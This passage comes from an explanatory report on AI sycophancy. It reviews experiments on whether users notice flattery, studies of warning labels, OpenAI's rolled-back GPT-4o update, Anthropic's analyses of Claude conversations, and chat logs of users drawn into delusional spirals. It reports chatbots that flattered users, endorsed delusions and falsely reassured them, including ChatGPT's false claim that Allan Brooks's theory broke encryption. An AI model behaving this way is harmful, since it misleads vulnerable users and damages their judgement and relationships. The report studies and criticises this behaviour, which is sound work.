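Some people who notice sycophancy don't resist it, because they like it. Noshin and colleagues estimated that about 10 per cent of the discussions expressed positive feelings about sycophancy or related behaviour, slightly more than expressed serious concerns. Users who were lonely, distressed or recovering from trauma often valued the affirmation as comfort, which can be worth having even from a chatbot whose judgements are useless. Some compared the affirmation to the unconditional acceptance that certain therapists offer.

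### Agreement that looks impartial

A person can see that a chatbot agrees with them and still consider it fair. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, participants viewed the agreeable political chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased. The researchers had instructed both kinds how to respond to the user's opinion, so a participant who recognised this would have rated both as biased. This is good evidence that people overlook a slant in their own favour, but weaker evidence that they overlook a one-sided selection of facts, because participants judged the chatbot as a whole.

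Cheng and colleagues found a similar preference in their experiments on quarrels. The table shows how much higher people rated the chatbot that approved of their conduct than the one that disapproved. Trust in performance means believing that an adviser is capable and dependable, and moral trust means believing that it is honest and well-meaning. The trust scales ran from 0 to 7 and the others from 1 to 7.

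| Experiment | Quality of response | Trust in performance | Moral trust | Likelihood of using it again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with warm or machine-like wording | +0.64 | +0.47 | +0.61 | +0.83 |
| Imagined conflict, with advice labelled as human or AI | +0.90 | +0.68 | +0.68 | +0.96 |
| Own conflict, live chat | +0.46 | +0.43 | +0.45 | +0.61 |

Participants often called the approving chatbot "objective", "fair" or "honest". According to the preprint by Cheng and colleagues, they mentioned objectivity about equally often whichever chatbot they had used. Each chatbot's verdict was set before the conversation began, so neither was objective, and people seem to have judged the impartiality of both poorly.

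The mistake may also make the advice more powerful. In the experiment that labelled advice as human or AI, approval made people feel more in the right and less willing to repair the relationship, and the effect was larger among those who considered the adviser more objective. This is a correlation, and the influence could run the other way, since people persuaded by the advice are likely to call it objective.

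People can reasonably trust a source more when it agrees with them. Suppose a person is 80 per cent sure of a claim and thinks a source is equally likely to be an expert, who is right nine times in ten, or a guesser, who agrees or disagrees at random. The expert would agree with this person 74 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1) and the guesser 50 per cent. Agreement therefore raises the probability that the source is an expert from 50 to 60 per cent, while disagreement lowers it to 34 per cent.

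If the source could also be a flatterer, who always agrees, and all three kinds of source are equally likely, the probability that it is an expert is 33 per cent before it agrees and still 33 per cent afterwards (0.74 ÷ 2.24). Agreement is then no longer a reason to trust the source, though disagreement rules out the flatterer. People who call the agreeable chatbot unbiased are reasoning like the naive user in the simulations.

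These comparisons set approval against open disapproval, so they can't show whether people overtrusted approval or were put off by disapproval. Naveed and Fain also tested a default chatbot, which people rated as more trustworthy than the objective version. But people did not trust the two sycophantic versions significantly more than the default. The loss of trust from challenging people was therefore easier to detect than any gain from extra agreement. Naveed and Fain point out that this fits poorly with what people say they want, citing an international survey by Coelho and Hale in which people mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value they hoped for in AI.

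In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, Yu and Rau (2026) showed people responses with five increasing degrees of validation. Participants perceived more sycophancy as the level rose, so they could tell the degrees apart when asked about it in a questionnaire. Trust and perceived competence rose with validation up to a point and then fell.

That pattern could reconcile the other results. A chatbot that condemns the user would fall on the low left side of the curve, and a default chatbot near the top, where slightly more agreement makes little difference. The pattern would also mean that the crudest flattery is the least dangerous, because people begin to distrust it. A moderately agreeable chatbot would keep their trust, much as the simulated chatbots that agreed only some of the time were harder to detect.

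### A change in one's own confidence

A researcher could test whether people notice their confidence rising by asking them after a conversation how sure they were before it, then comparing the answer with their original rating. Someone who went from 60 to 80 but remembers starting at 75 has noticed only 5 of the 20 points. Most of the experiments described here took a different approach. Naveed and Fain, for example, asked people to rate their confidence before and after each discussion, then calculated the change. These ratings show whether confidence changed, but researchers have to infer whether the person noticed.

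The inference is plausible but far from certain. Some people evidently notice that a chatbot has made them more confident, since participants in the shorter study by Ibrahim and colleagues credited the agreeable chatbot with doing so. But they may not notice that they have no good reason to be more confident, and a memory test would not reveal that.

Bo and colleagues' students could see on their screens how accurately each program performed, a check that isn't available to someone asking a chatbot about a supplement or a family quarrel. The students reported significantly more improvement with the less sycophantic chatbot. But they rated the two chatbots about equally helpful and reliable, even though they had seen the poorer result from the more sycophantic one's advice.

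People sometimes notice sycophancy only much later. One of the Reddit users had been certain that a project would succeed, and realised that this certainty rested on ChatGPT's flattery only when others began complaining about it. The user felt foolish, lost all motivation and gave up the project. This is a single story, which Noshin and colleagues paraphrased to protect the writer's identity, but it shows how hard a late correction can be. Learning that the praise was worthless gave the user no evidence that the project was bad. They should have returned to their earlier level of confidence, but by then they probably could not remember how confident they had been before the praise.

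### Why selection is hard to see

The simplest explanation is that when a chatbot leaves something out, as in the supplement example, the user has nothing to look up. Bo and colleagues' ratings offer some support. The students judged the two chatbots similar in most respects but gave the less sycophantic one significantly higher marks for suggesting alternative ideas. They could see what was missing from one chatbot because they had used the other, whereas an ordinary user reads a single answer and has nothing to compare it with.

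People also have little reason to check an answer that agrees with them. The ratings of political chatbots fit this idea, since people suspected bias in the chatbots that disagreed with them. If people look things up mainly when they are suspicious, they will be least likely to check the answers that most need it. However, ratings of bias are only indirect evidence of what people would do. A direct test would compare how often people look something up after a welcome answer and after an unwelcome one.

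A third explanation is that the slant often starts with the user, who doesn't notice it. Participants in Leung and Urminsky's research did not realise that their internet searches were one-sided, and a leading question to a chatbot can be even harder to notice. Batista and Griffiths give the example of two questions, whether films are getting longer and whether they are getting shorter. Either is likely to get a yes, but each person asks only one and never sees the answer to the other.

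In tests by the AI Security Institute (AISI), small changes in wording affected how sycophantic models were. Sycophancy was lowest after a plain statement, higher after one that began "I believe", and highest after "I am convinced". It was also higher when the user expressed a belief in the first person than when the prompt attributed it to "the user". Few people who say they are convinced would think of it as an instruction to agree, so they may take the extra agreement as a further reason to be sure.

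AISI found more sycophancy on hobbies and social relationships than on medical and mental health topics. This may reflect stronger safeguards where mistakes are dangerous. It also means that models agree most readily on subjects where users have the fewest sources to check the answer against. Someone who asks whether they were unfair to a friend, for example, can't look up the answer as they could for a drug interaction.

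### Flattery that people recognise

Users may not correct for sycophancy even when they notice it, although all three explanations assume they would. In *Insincere Flattery Actually Works*, a 2010 marketing paper, Chan and Sengupta found that flattery can keep influencing people's behaviour after they recognise it as insincere. It is an open question how far this applies to chatbots, because a compliment from an advertiser differs from a chatbot's judgement about who is right in a quarrel.

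Cheng and colleagues also found that people rated advice as lower in quality and trusted it less when told it came from an AI rather than another person. Moral trust fell by 1.09 points, more than approval had raised it in any of the three experiments. But this distrust did not measurably weaken the effect of approval on people's sense of being in the right.

Some users say they discount flattery. Three students in Bo and colleagues' study treated an upbeat, agreeable tone as a warning sign that an answer might be wrong, but none of them was among the seven who recognised sycophancy in the experiment. One said, "the agreement makes me take things with a grain of salt". The student who said this blamed their own uninformed questions for doing worse.

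Their rule of thumb could hardly have worked, because the researchers designed the two chatbots to have similar sentiment and to differ in whether they endorsed mistakes. A user who watches for gushing will miss a calm, technical answer that accepts a wrong assumption. Tone may be a better guide to sycophancy in commercial chatbots, which may often flatter and agree at the same time. Noshin and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which agreement lowered trust when the chatbot was also very friendly, because people found the combination inauthentic.

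### Warning labels

In their 2025 preprint, Cheng and colleagues suggested that people's preferences might change once sycophancy became visible, as happens when a confidant turns out to be insincere. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues later tested this in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026). They asked 2,610 people to discuss a real conflict from their lives with an approving version of GPT-4o, set up as in the earlier live-chat experiment.

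One group saw no label, while the others saw one in a banner that stayed at the top of the screen throughout the chat. A basic label identified the chatbot only as an AI and not human. A sycophancy label also included the warning, "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong." A harm label included that warning and a statement that such behaviour damages people's relationships and well-being.

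The basic label had no detectable effect on any outcome measured. This matters for policy because the researchers say recent legislative proposals on the social use of AI focus on plain disclosure. The table shows the effects of the two stronger labels compared with no label, in standard deviations, with 95 per cent confidence intervals in brackets.

| Outcome | Sycophancy label | Harm label |
|---|---|---|
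| Moral trust | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in performance | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Perceived objectivity | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of using it again | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Being in the right | −0.08 (−0.19 to +0.03) | −0.09 (−0.20 to +0.02) |
| Willingness to repair | +0.06 (−0.05 to +0.17) | −0.01 (−0.12 to +0.09) |

All the changes in the first four rows are statistically significant, and none in the last two rows are. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that labels change how people see a sycophantic chatbot without reliably reducing its influence, so they may give a false sense of protection.

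The paper's title leaves out the important qualifier "reliably". The estimated fall in people's sense of being in the right is not much smaller than the fall in perceived objectivity, so the labels' effects on perception and influence differ less than the significance tests suggest. The researchers had also decided in advance to count a label as ineffective only if they could rule out an improvement of 0.15 standard deviations. Neither label meets that standard for people's sense of being in the right, since improvements of 0.19 and 0.20 remain possible. For willingness to repair, only the harm label meets it.

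Any benefit from the warnings is still likely to be small. In the earlier live-chat experiment, people who received approval and those who received disapproval ended roughly 0.6 standard deviations apart in how much they thought they were in the right, judging from the margin of error. The estimated effect of the warnings is about an eighth of that gap, and the most favourable figure in the table is about a third of it.

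The result of the labelling experiment is harder to interpret because everyone in it talked to an approving chatbot. People usually already believe they were in the right in a quarrel, so someone who took the warning seriously and ignored the chatbot completely would still give themselves a high rating. If the chatbot had raised ratings only a little, even a perfectly effective label could have lowered them only a little. Adding a group with a neutral chatbot would have shown how much the approving chatbot raised ratings.

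Ibrahim and colleagues offer several explanations for the gap, none of which they tested. Labels may change what people think of a chatbot on reflection without changing how understood and cared for they feel. Their data are consistent with this, since neither warning significantly reduced that feeling. People may also believe that flattery sways others but not themselves, or the label may make them think they understand the system well enough to rely on it safely.

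More fundamentally, the warning is too general to act on. Users learn from it that the chatbot may agree with them when they are wrong, but not whether they are wrong now. In the supplement example, a user who believed the warning would still not know about the seven unfavourable trials.

The findings may apply to more than quarrels. *Inoculating Citizens against Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Marvel and Ju, 2026), which Ibrahim and colleagues cite, found that warning labels did not reduce the overconfidence that sycophantic AI produced in political discussions.

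People can resist a chatbot after a warning, at least when the warning suits them. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans talked with ChatGPT for three rounds about an economic misconception they held. Some first read a short message stating that the model was biased against their side, and ChatGPT persuaded them less than it persuaded people who had read a neutral message.

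This warning may have worked better than a sycophancy label because it gave people a reason to reject something unwelcome rather than something they were glad to hear. But the experiments also differed in subject and in what they measured. The warning's effect was also undesirable, because it helped people hold on to a mistake the chatbot was trying to correct.

### How false statements compare

People can check hallucinations, but they don't always do so. Much of the advice that misled students in Bo and colleagues' experiment was plainly wrong. One student reported being unable to identify wrong information in the experiment, and said this is easy for people who know the field well. A beginner may miss false statements as often as selective ones, but false statements are easier to catch later by looking them up or asking someone who knows the subject.

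The sycophancy banner applied to a whole conversation, so it is fairer to compare it with the general notice that a chatbot may make mistakes than with a fact-checker's label, which marks one particular claim as false. Ibrahim and colleagues cite research by Martel and Rand in which fact-checkers' labels reduced belief in false content and made people less likely to share it, but they say it is unclear whether the general notice does any good.

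General warnings may do little against either sycophancy or hallucination. In a study by Puppart and Aru, a short lesson in AI literacy did not make people rely less on ChatGPT's incorrect recommendations. Specific warnings are much easier to write for hallucination, because a checker can label an invented trial but can't label a one-sided answer without knowing what a balanced one would have contained.

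Checking the citations would not reveal the omission either, because the links to the three real trials would all work. A chatbot that searches for evidence could list every study it found, including those it left out of its answer. The supplement user would then see ten trials in the list but only three in the answer, and could ask about the other seven.

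## Records of real conversations and reported cases

Most of the experiments above lasted minutes, and no ethics committee would let researchers lead someone into a serious delusion. Company records and users' own chat logs cover much longer conversations, on subjects users cared about enough to bring up. These records are harder to interpret because nobody chose at random which users got an agreeable chatbot.

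### The GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and it reached all users the next day. According to VentureBeat (2025), users widely reported that ChatGPT had become excessively flattering and supported delusions. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on 27 April and began rolling back the update on 28 April. The rollback took about a day.

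OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. A longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), followed on 2 May. It explains that several reward signals score a model's answers during training, and their relative weights shape how the model behaves. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

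For example, suppose the primary signal gives a candid answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, while users' ratings give the candid answer 5 and the flattering one 9. If the primary signal counts for 90 per cent of the total, the candid answer wins by 7.7 to 6.3. If it counts for 60 per cent, the flattering answer wins by 7.2 to 6.8, although the scores themselves are the same.

OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and the company did not publish a test that removed one change at a time. User ratings were probably one cause, but how much they contributed is unknown.

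OpenAI's tests before release missed the sycophancy for a related reason. None of its checks for new models tested for sycophancy, and its other automated tests looked good. The small number of users who tried the model also seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the users' response.

The developer therefore relied partly on user approval both to train the model and to decide whether the training had worked. A check that favours agreement is unlikely to catch a model that has learned to agree too much. Yet users complained within days, so quick ratings of answers seem to have been a poor guide to what people thought after using the model for longer.

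Before the update, OpenAI had used its hallucination tests mainly to track progress rather than to block releases. It promised that hallucination, deception and personality problems could all block future releases.

### Anthropic's records of Claude

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. (Sharma also led Anthropic's 2023 study of how human ratings reward agreement.) To protect privacy, they relied on automated ratings and summaries. One version of Claude filtered out irrelevant conversations, and a more capable one rated the rest.

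The researchers studied "disempowerment", which includes handing moral judgements and personal decisions to a chatbot. It also includes reality distortion, where a conversation could give the user false beliefs. They found severe potential for this in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300 according to Anthropic. In 0.048 per cent, or about 1 in 2,100, the user showed signs of having adopted a distorted belief. Some of these users ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators, and most still held the belief when the conversation ended.

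The rating scale does not separate hallucination from sycophancy, since "severe" covers both confirming a delusion and supplying fabricated information. But Sharma and colleagues also examined how the distortion arose in about 7,200 conversations rated moderate or severe. The most common mechanism was sycophantic validation, followed by unjustified precision about things nobody could know, while fabrication was rare.

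This is the best evidence from ordinary use that agreement distorts beliefs more often than invention does. However, the method probably undercounts invention, because a grader can see from a transcript that Claude has endorsed a user's suspicion but would usually have to look up a medical trial to find out that it was invented.

The overall rates could be too low or too high. Most people who adopt a false belief don't announce it, so many cases will be missing. But a grader that wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in 2,000 would produce a rate of 0.05 per cent even with no real cases. The researchers report that over 95 per cent of ratings were within one severity level of a human's, which is too loose a standard to rule out errors this rare.

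To learn how users felt about such conversations, the researchers analysed more than 500,000 other conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for reality distortion had a higher share of positive ratings than average, as did those in which users appeared to have adopted a false belief. Ratings were well below average when users had acted on Claude's advice and regretted it.

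The contrast suggests that people like these conversations until they discover a problem, but the method partly produces this contrast. Remarks such as "you've opened my eyes" counted as signs of an adopted belief, and someone who writes that is likely to leave a good rating. Expressions of regret counted as signs of a regretted action. The result for potential distortion doesn't have this flaw, though it still comes only from people who chose to leave a rating.

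Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts likely to draw out disempowering answers, generated 32 answers to each, and scored them with the preference model. Selecting the highest-scoring answers didn't make disempowering ones much more or less common. A general training signal for honesty and helpfulness may therefore do little to prevent such answers, even if it doesn't encourage them.

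A later study, Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), measured sycophancy itself. Among a million conversations from March and April 2026, researchers found about 38,000 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. An automated grader judged whether Claude was willing to push back, held its position when challenged, kept praise in proportion and spoke frankly. It found sycophancy in 9 per cent of these conversations overall, but in 25 per cent of those about relationships and 38 per cent of those about spirituality.

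These rates are far higher than the 1 in 1,300 because they include mild cases and cover only requests for guidance. The figure for spirituality is the hardest to interpret, since people disagree about what evidence would justify a spiritual belief. The problem is clearer in relationships, where Claude sometimes agreed that a partner was in the wrong after hearing only one side, or helped users read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness.

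Claude was twice as likely to be sycophantic when users pushed back (18 per cent compared with 9). Anthropic used such patterns to create training examples for its next models. It then had the new models continue real conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic. In conversations about relationships, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6, though other changes between the models may have contributed. The study did not include user ratings, and Anthropic says it can't tell from transcripts whether Claude changed anyone's mind.

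### Logs from people who experienced delusions

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, March 2026) examines the conversations of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. The researchers found participants through a survey, referrals from journalists and the Human Line Project, a support group for people harmed by AI. The logs contained 391,562 messages, mostly exchanged with GPT-4o. One participant died by suicide, and others suffered serious damage to their relationships or careers.

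The researchers drew up 28 codes for what users and chatbots did, such as expressing a delusional belief or praising the user. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, read each message with the three before it and scored how well each code fitted. To check the results, three people independently judged 20 messages for each code. For each code, the table gives the average share of a participant's chatbot messages that received it, and how many of the model's flags in the check most of the human judges agreed with. The last column relates the codes to the terms used in this report.

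| What the chatbot did | Share of its messages | Upheld by human judges | Closest type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praised or encouraged the user | 65.0% | 15 of 18 | Praise |
| Ascribed grand significance to the user or their ideas | 37.5% | 4 of 13 | Praise |
| Misrepresented its own abilities | 36.7% | 5 of 14 | False statement |
| Endorsed a delusional belief | 29.4% | 9 of 12 | False statement that agrees with the user |
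| Implied that it was sentient | 21.2% | 13 of 14 | Unfounded statement |
| Dismissed evidence against the favoured belief | 2.7% | None flagged in the check | One-sided treatment of evidence |

Moore and colleagues say the 37.5 per cent figure measures how often the chatbot ascribed grand significance to the user, but their code also covers grand claims about the ideas under discussion. In one example, the chatbot said an idea was the kind that becomes "multibillion-dollar IP". More importantly, human judges upheld only 4 of the 13 messages flagged for this code. If that proportion held for all the flagged messages, the true rate would be about 12 per cent, though with so few messages checked it could plausibly be from 3 to 23 per cent.

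Praise and false statements were both common in these logs, so the logs cannot show what effect either would have had alone. They also provide little information about one-sided selection of evidence, because the closest code applies only when the chatbot mentions contrary evidence and then dismisses it, not when it leaves that evidence out.

The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether 65 per cent is an unusual amount of praise. That would require logs from people who used the same chatbots just as heavily and came to no harm. If those people received as much praise, praise alone could not explain why some users became delusional and others didn't. Every log contained delusions because the researchers excluded logs that showed no evidence of them. The researchers say their codes describe these participants and can't identify delusional conversations in general.

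*The Dynamics of Delusion* analyses the same 19 people's chat logs to measure how users and chatbots influenced each other. A user's delusional message had a strong but brief effect on the chatbot's next reply, while the chatbot's effect on the user was weaker but lasted longer. The largest accumulated influence was that of the chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones. Once it had endorsed a delusion, it tended to keep doing so, and in about a quarter of its messages, an earlier endorsement raised the odds of another more than sevenfold.

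This fits Luthra's suspicion, based on tests with simulated users, that a chatbot's approving replies make further approval more likely. But the log analysis relies on the order of messages, so a lasting cause outside the model could produce the same pattern. For instance, a conversation that stayed on a mystical subject for an hour would contain many similar replies, even if no reply influenced the next.

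### Allan Brooks's discovery

Kashmir Hill and Dylan Freedman of The New York Times analysed one man's entire conversation with ChatGPT for *Chatbots Can Go Into a Delusional Spiral* (2025). Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter who lived near Toronto and had no history of mental illness, talked to the chatbot for about 300 hours over three weeks in May 2025. He began by asking for a simple explanation of pi, after his son showed him a video about it.

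The conversation moved to number theory and physics, and ChatGPT praised Brooks's remarks about the limits of current methods. Brooks and ChatGPT developed a supposed theory in which numbers change over time. ChatGPT told him that the theory could break the encryption that protects the internet, and Brooks contacted security experts and government agencies to warn them. He asked more than 50 times whether the discovery was real, and ChatGPT reassured him each time.

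| What ChatGPT did | Type | Could a fact-check have caught it? |
|---|---|---|
| Called his early remarks insightful | Praise | No |
| Named people without degrees who had changed the world, such as Leonardo da Vinci, when he doubted himself | One-sided selection | No, because such people existed |
| Assured him that the theory was sound | False reassurance | Yes, by a mathematician |
| Reported that a simulation had broken standard encryption | False statement that also supported his belief | Yes, by someone able to repeat the test |

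The list of famous people is a clear example of selection. It left out the far larger number of people without training who wrongly thought they had made a mathematical discovery. But Brooks would probably not have warned governments if the chatbot had only praised him and cited Leonardo. The false report about encryption gave him a reason to act, and the earlier praise may have made that report easier to believe.

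Brooks kept checking whether his theory was real, but he asked the same chatbot in the same conversation, so 50 reassurances gave him little more evidence than one would have. He finally described the theory to Google's Gemini, which told him the chance that it was real was close to zero. However, when the reporters gave Gemini and Claude parts of the original conversation to continue, both responded much as ChatGPT had. Starting a new conversation may have helped Brooks more than switching to another company's chatbot.

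All this happened after OpenAI withdrew the April update. OpenAI described the restored version of GPT-4o as more balanced, but it could still support a false belief for weeks.

### How many cases there are

The most widely quoted figure comes from OpenAI, which estimated in October 2025 that about 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues (2026) calculate in *An Echo Chamber of One* that this would be roughly 560,000 of the 800 million weekly users OpenAI reported at the time. Nobody outside the company has validated the estimate, which is now more than a year old.

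That figure doesn't show how many people ChatGPT made ill. People with psychosis or mania also use chatbots, so some conversations would show these signs even if the chatbot had no effect on anyone. It also can't be compared with Anthropic's 0.048 per cent, because OpenAI counted users in a week and Anthropic counted conversations.

Clinical counts are much smaller. Olsen and colleagues, cited by Moore and colleagues, reviewed psychiatric case notes and found 38 patients for whom a chatbot may have played a harmful role. Clinicians don't routinely ask about chatbots, so their notes probably miss many cases. The 38 may also include patients whose illness would have taken the same course anyway.

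Seven lawsuits filed against OpenAI in November 2025 included allegations of delusions, dependency and suicide, which a court would need to test. The different counts of cases cannot simply be added together, because they may include the same people. Some of the 19 participants in the chat-log study had already appeared in the press, and Brooks helped the researchers find participants.

### Is "AI psychosis" a distinct condition?

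Journalists often call these cases "AI psychosis", which is not a recognised diagnosis. Au Yeung and colleagues, who include clinicians, set out the arguments on both sides and prefer "AI-associated psychosis" because it doesn't imply that the AI was the cause.

A recognised condition could prompt doctors to ask about chatbots, give researchers a common definition and put pressure on companies to prevent harm. The reported cases also seem to differ from other psychotic illnesses in that patients typically have delusions, often grandiose ones, but much less prominent hallucinations and disordered speech. People have long had delusions about technology, but a chatbot can reply and help to develop the belief.

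Opponents of a new diagnosis can answer that existing ones already cover such patients, and that doctors can record chatbot use as a trigger or source of stress, as they would a bereavement. A new label could add stigma and draw attention away from other harms, such as mania or repeated requests for reassurance in obsessive-compulsive disorder. It might also shape how people understand their own experiences, particularly if they learn about the condition from a chatbot.

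The practical benefits mostly don't require a new diagnosis. Au Yeung and colleagues themselves recommend that doctors ask about chatbot use whenever someone develops psychosis, whether or not a new diagnosis is adopted. The unusual pattern of symptoms is a better argument for one, but the evidence for that pattern comes largely from cases that reached the press because a chatbot was so prominent in them. A heavy chatbot user with hallucinations and disordered speech might receive an ordinary diagnosis of psychosis and never appear in the literature.

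Brooks's case shows how hard it is to tell a delusion from overconfidence. A psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages of his conversation for The New York Times saw signs of a manic episode with psychotic features, but his therapist doubted that he had been psychotic. The standard American psychiatric manual defines delusions as fixed beliefs that don't change in light of conflicting evidence. Brooks gave up his belief after consulting another chatbot, so it looks more like extreme overconfidence than a fixed delusion. The term "delusional spiral" therefore shouldn't be read as a diagnosis.

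### The problem of cause

Existing illness, heavy use and sycophancy often occur together, and each can increase the others. Someone who is becoming manic may sleep little and talk to a chatbot all night. Losing sleep can make mania worse, and longer conversations expose the person to more agreement from the chatbot. The log would be full of praise in any case, so the praise doesn't show whether the chatbot caused the illness, aggravated it or only gave the person's delusions their subject matter, as radio and television have done for earlier patients.

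None of the studies described here compared heavy users who became delusional with equally heavy users who didn't, matched for previous illness. If such a comparison showed that the first group's chatbots had been more sycophantic before the first delusional message, that would count against the idea that the chatbots were only echoing their users.

Logs record rare and severe outcomes that experiments would miss. If agreement led one user in 2,000 into a delusion, the three-week experiment, with 1,364 participants, would probably have produced no cases. Logs also show how a belief developed over hundreds of messages and what people did next, such as ending a relationship or writing to a government agency.

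A transcript doesn't show what the user would have believed without the chatbot. It is also a poor record of small changes in belief, because someone whose confidence rises from 60 to 70 is unlikely to mention it. An experiment in which thousands of people rate their confidence can detect an average shift of that size.

When a company tests a new model on some of its users, it normally combines random assignment with real conversations. OpenAI tested a more sycophantic GPT-4o this way before releasing the April update, and it could have asked those users and a comparison group how sure they were of what they had discussed. The results it described were about whether people liked the model.
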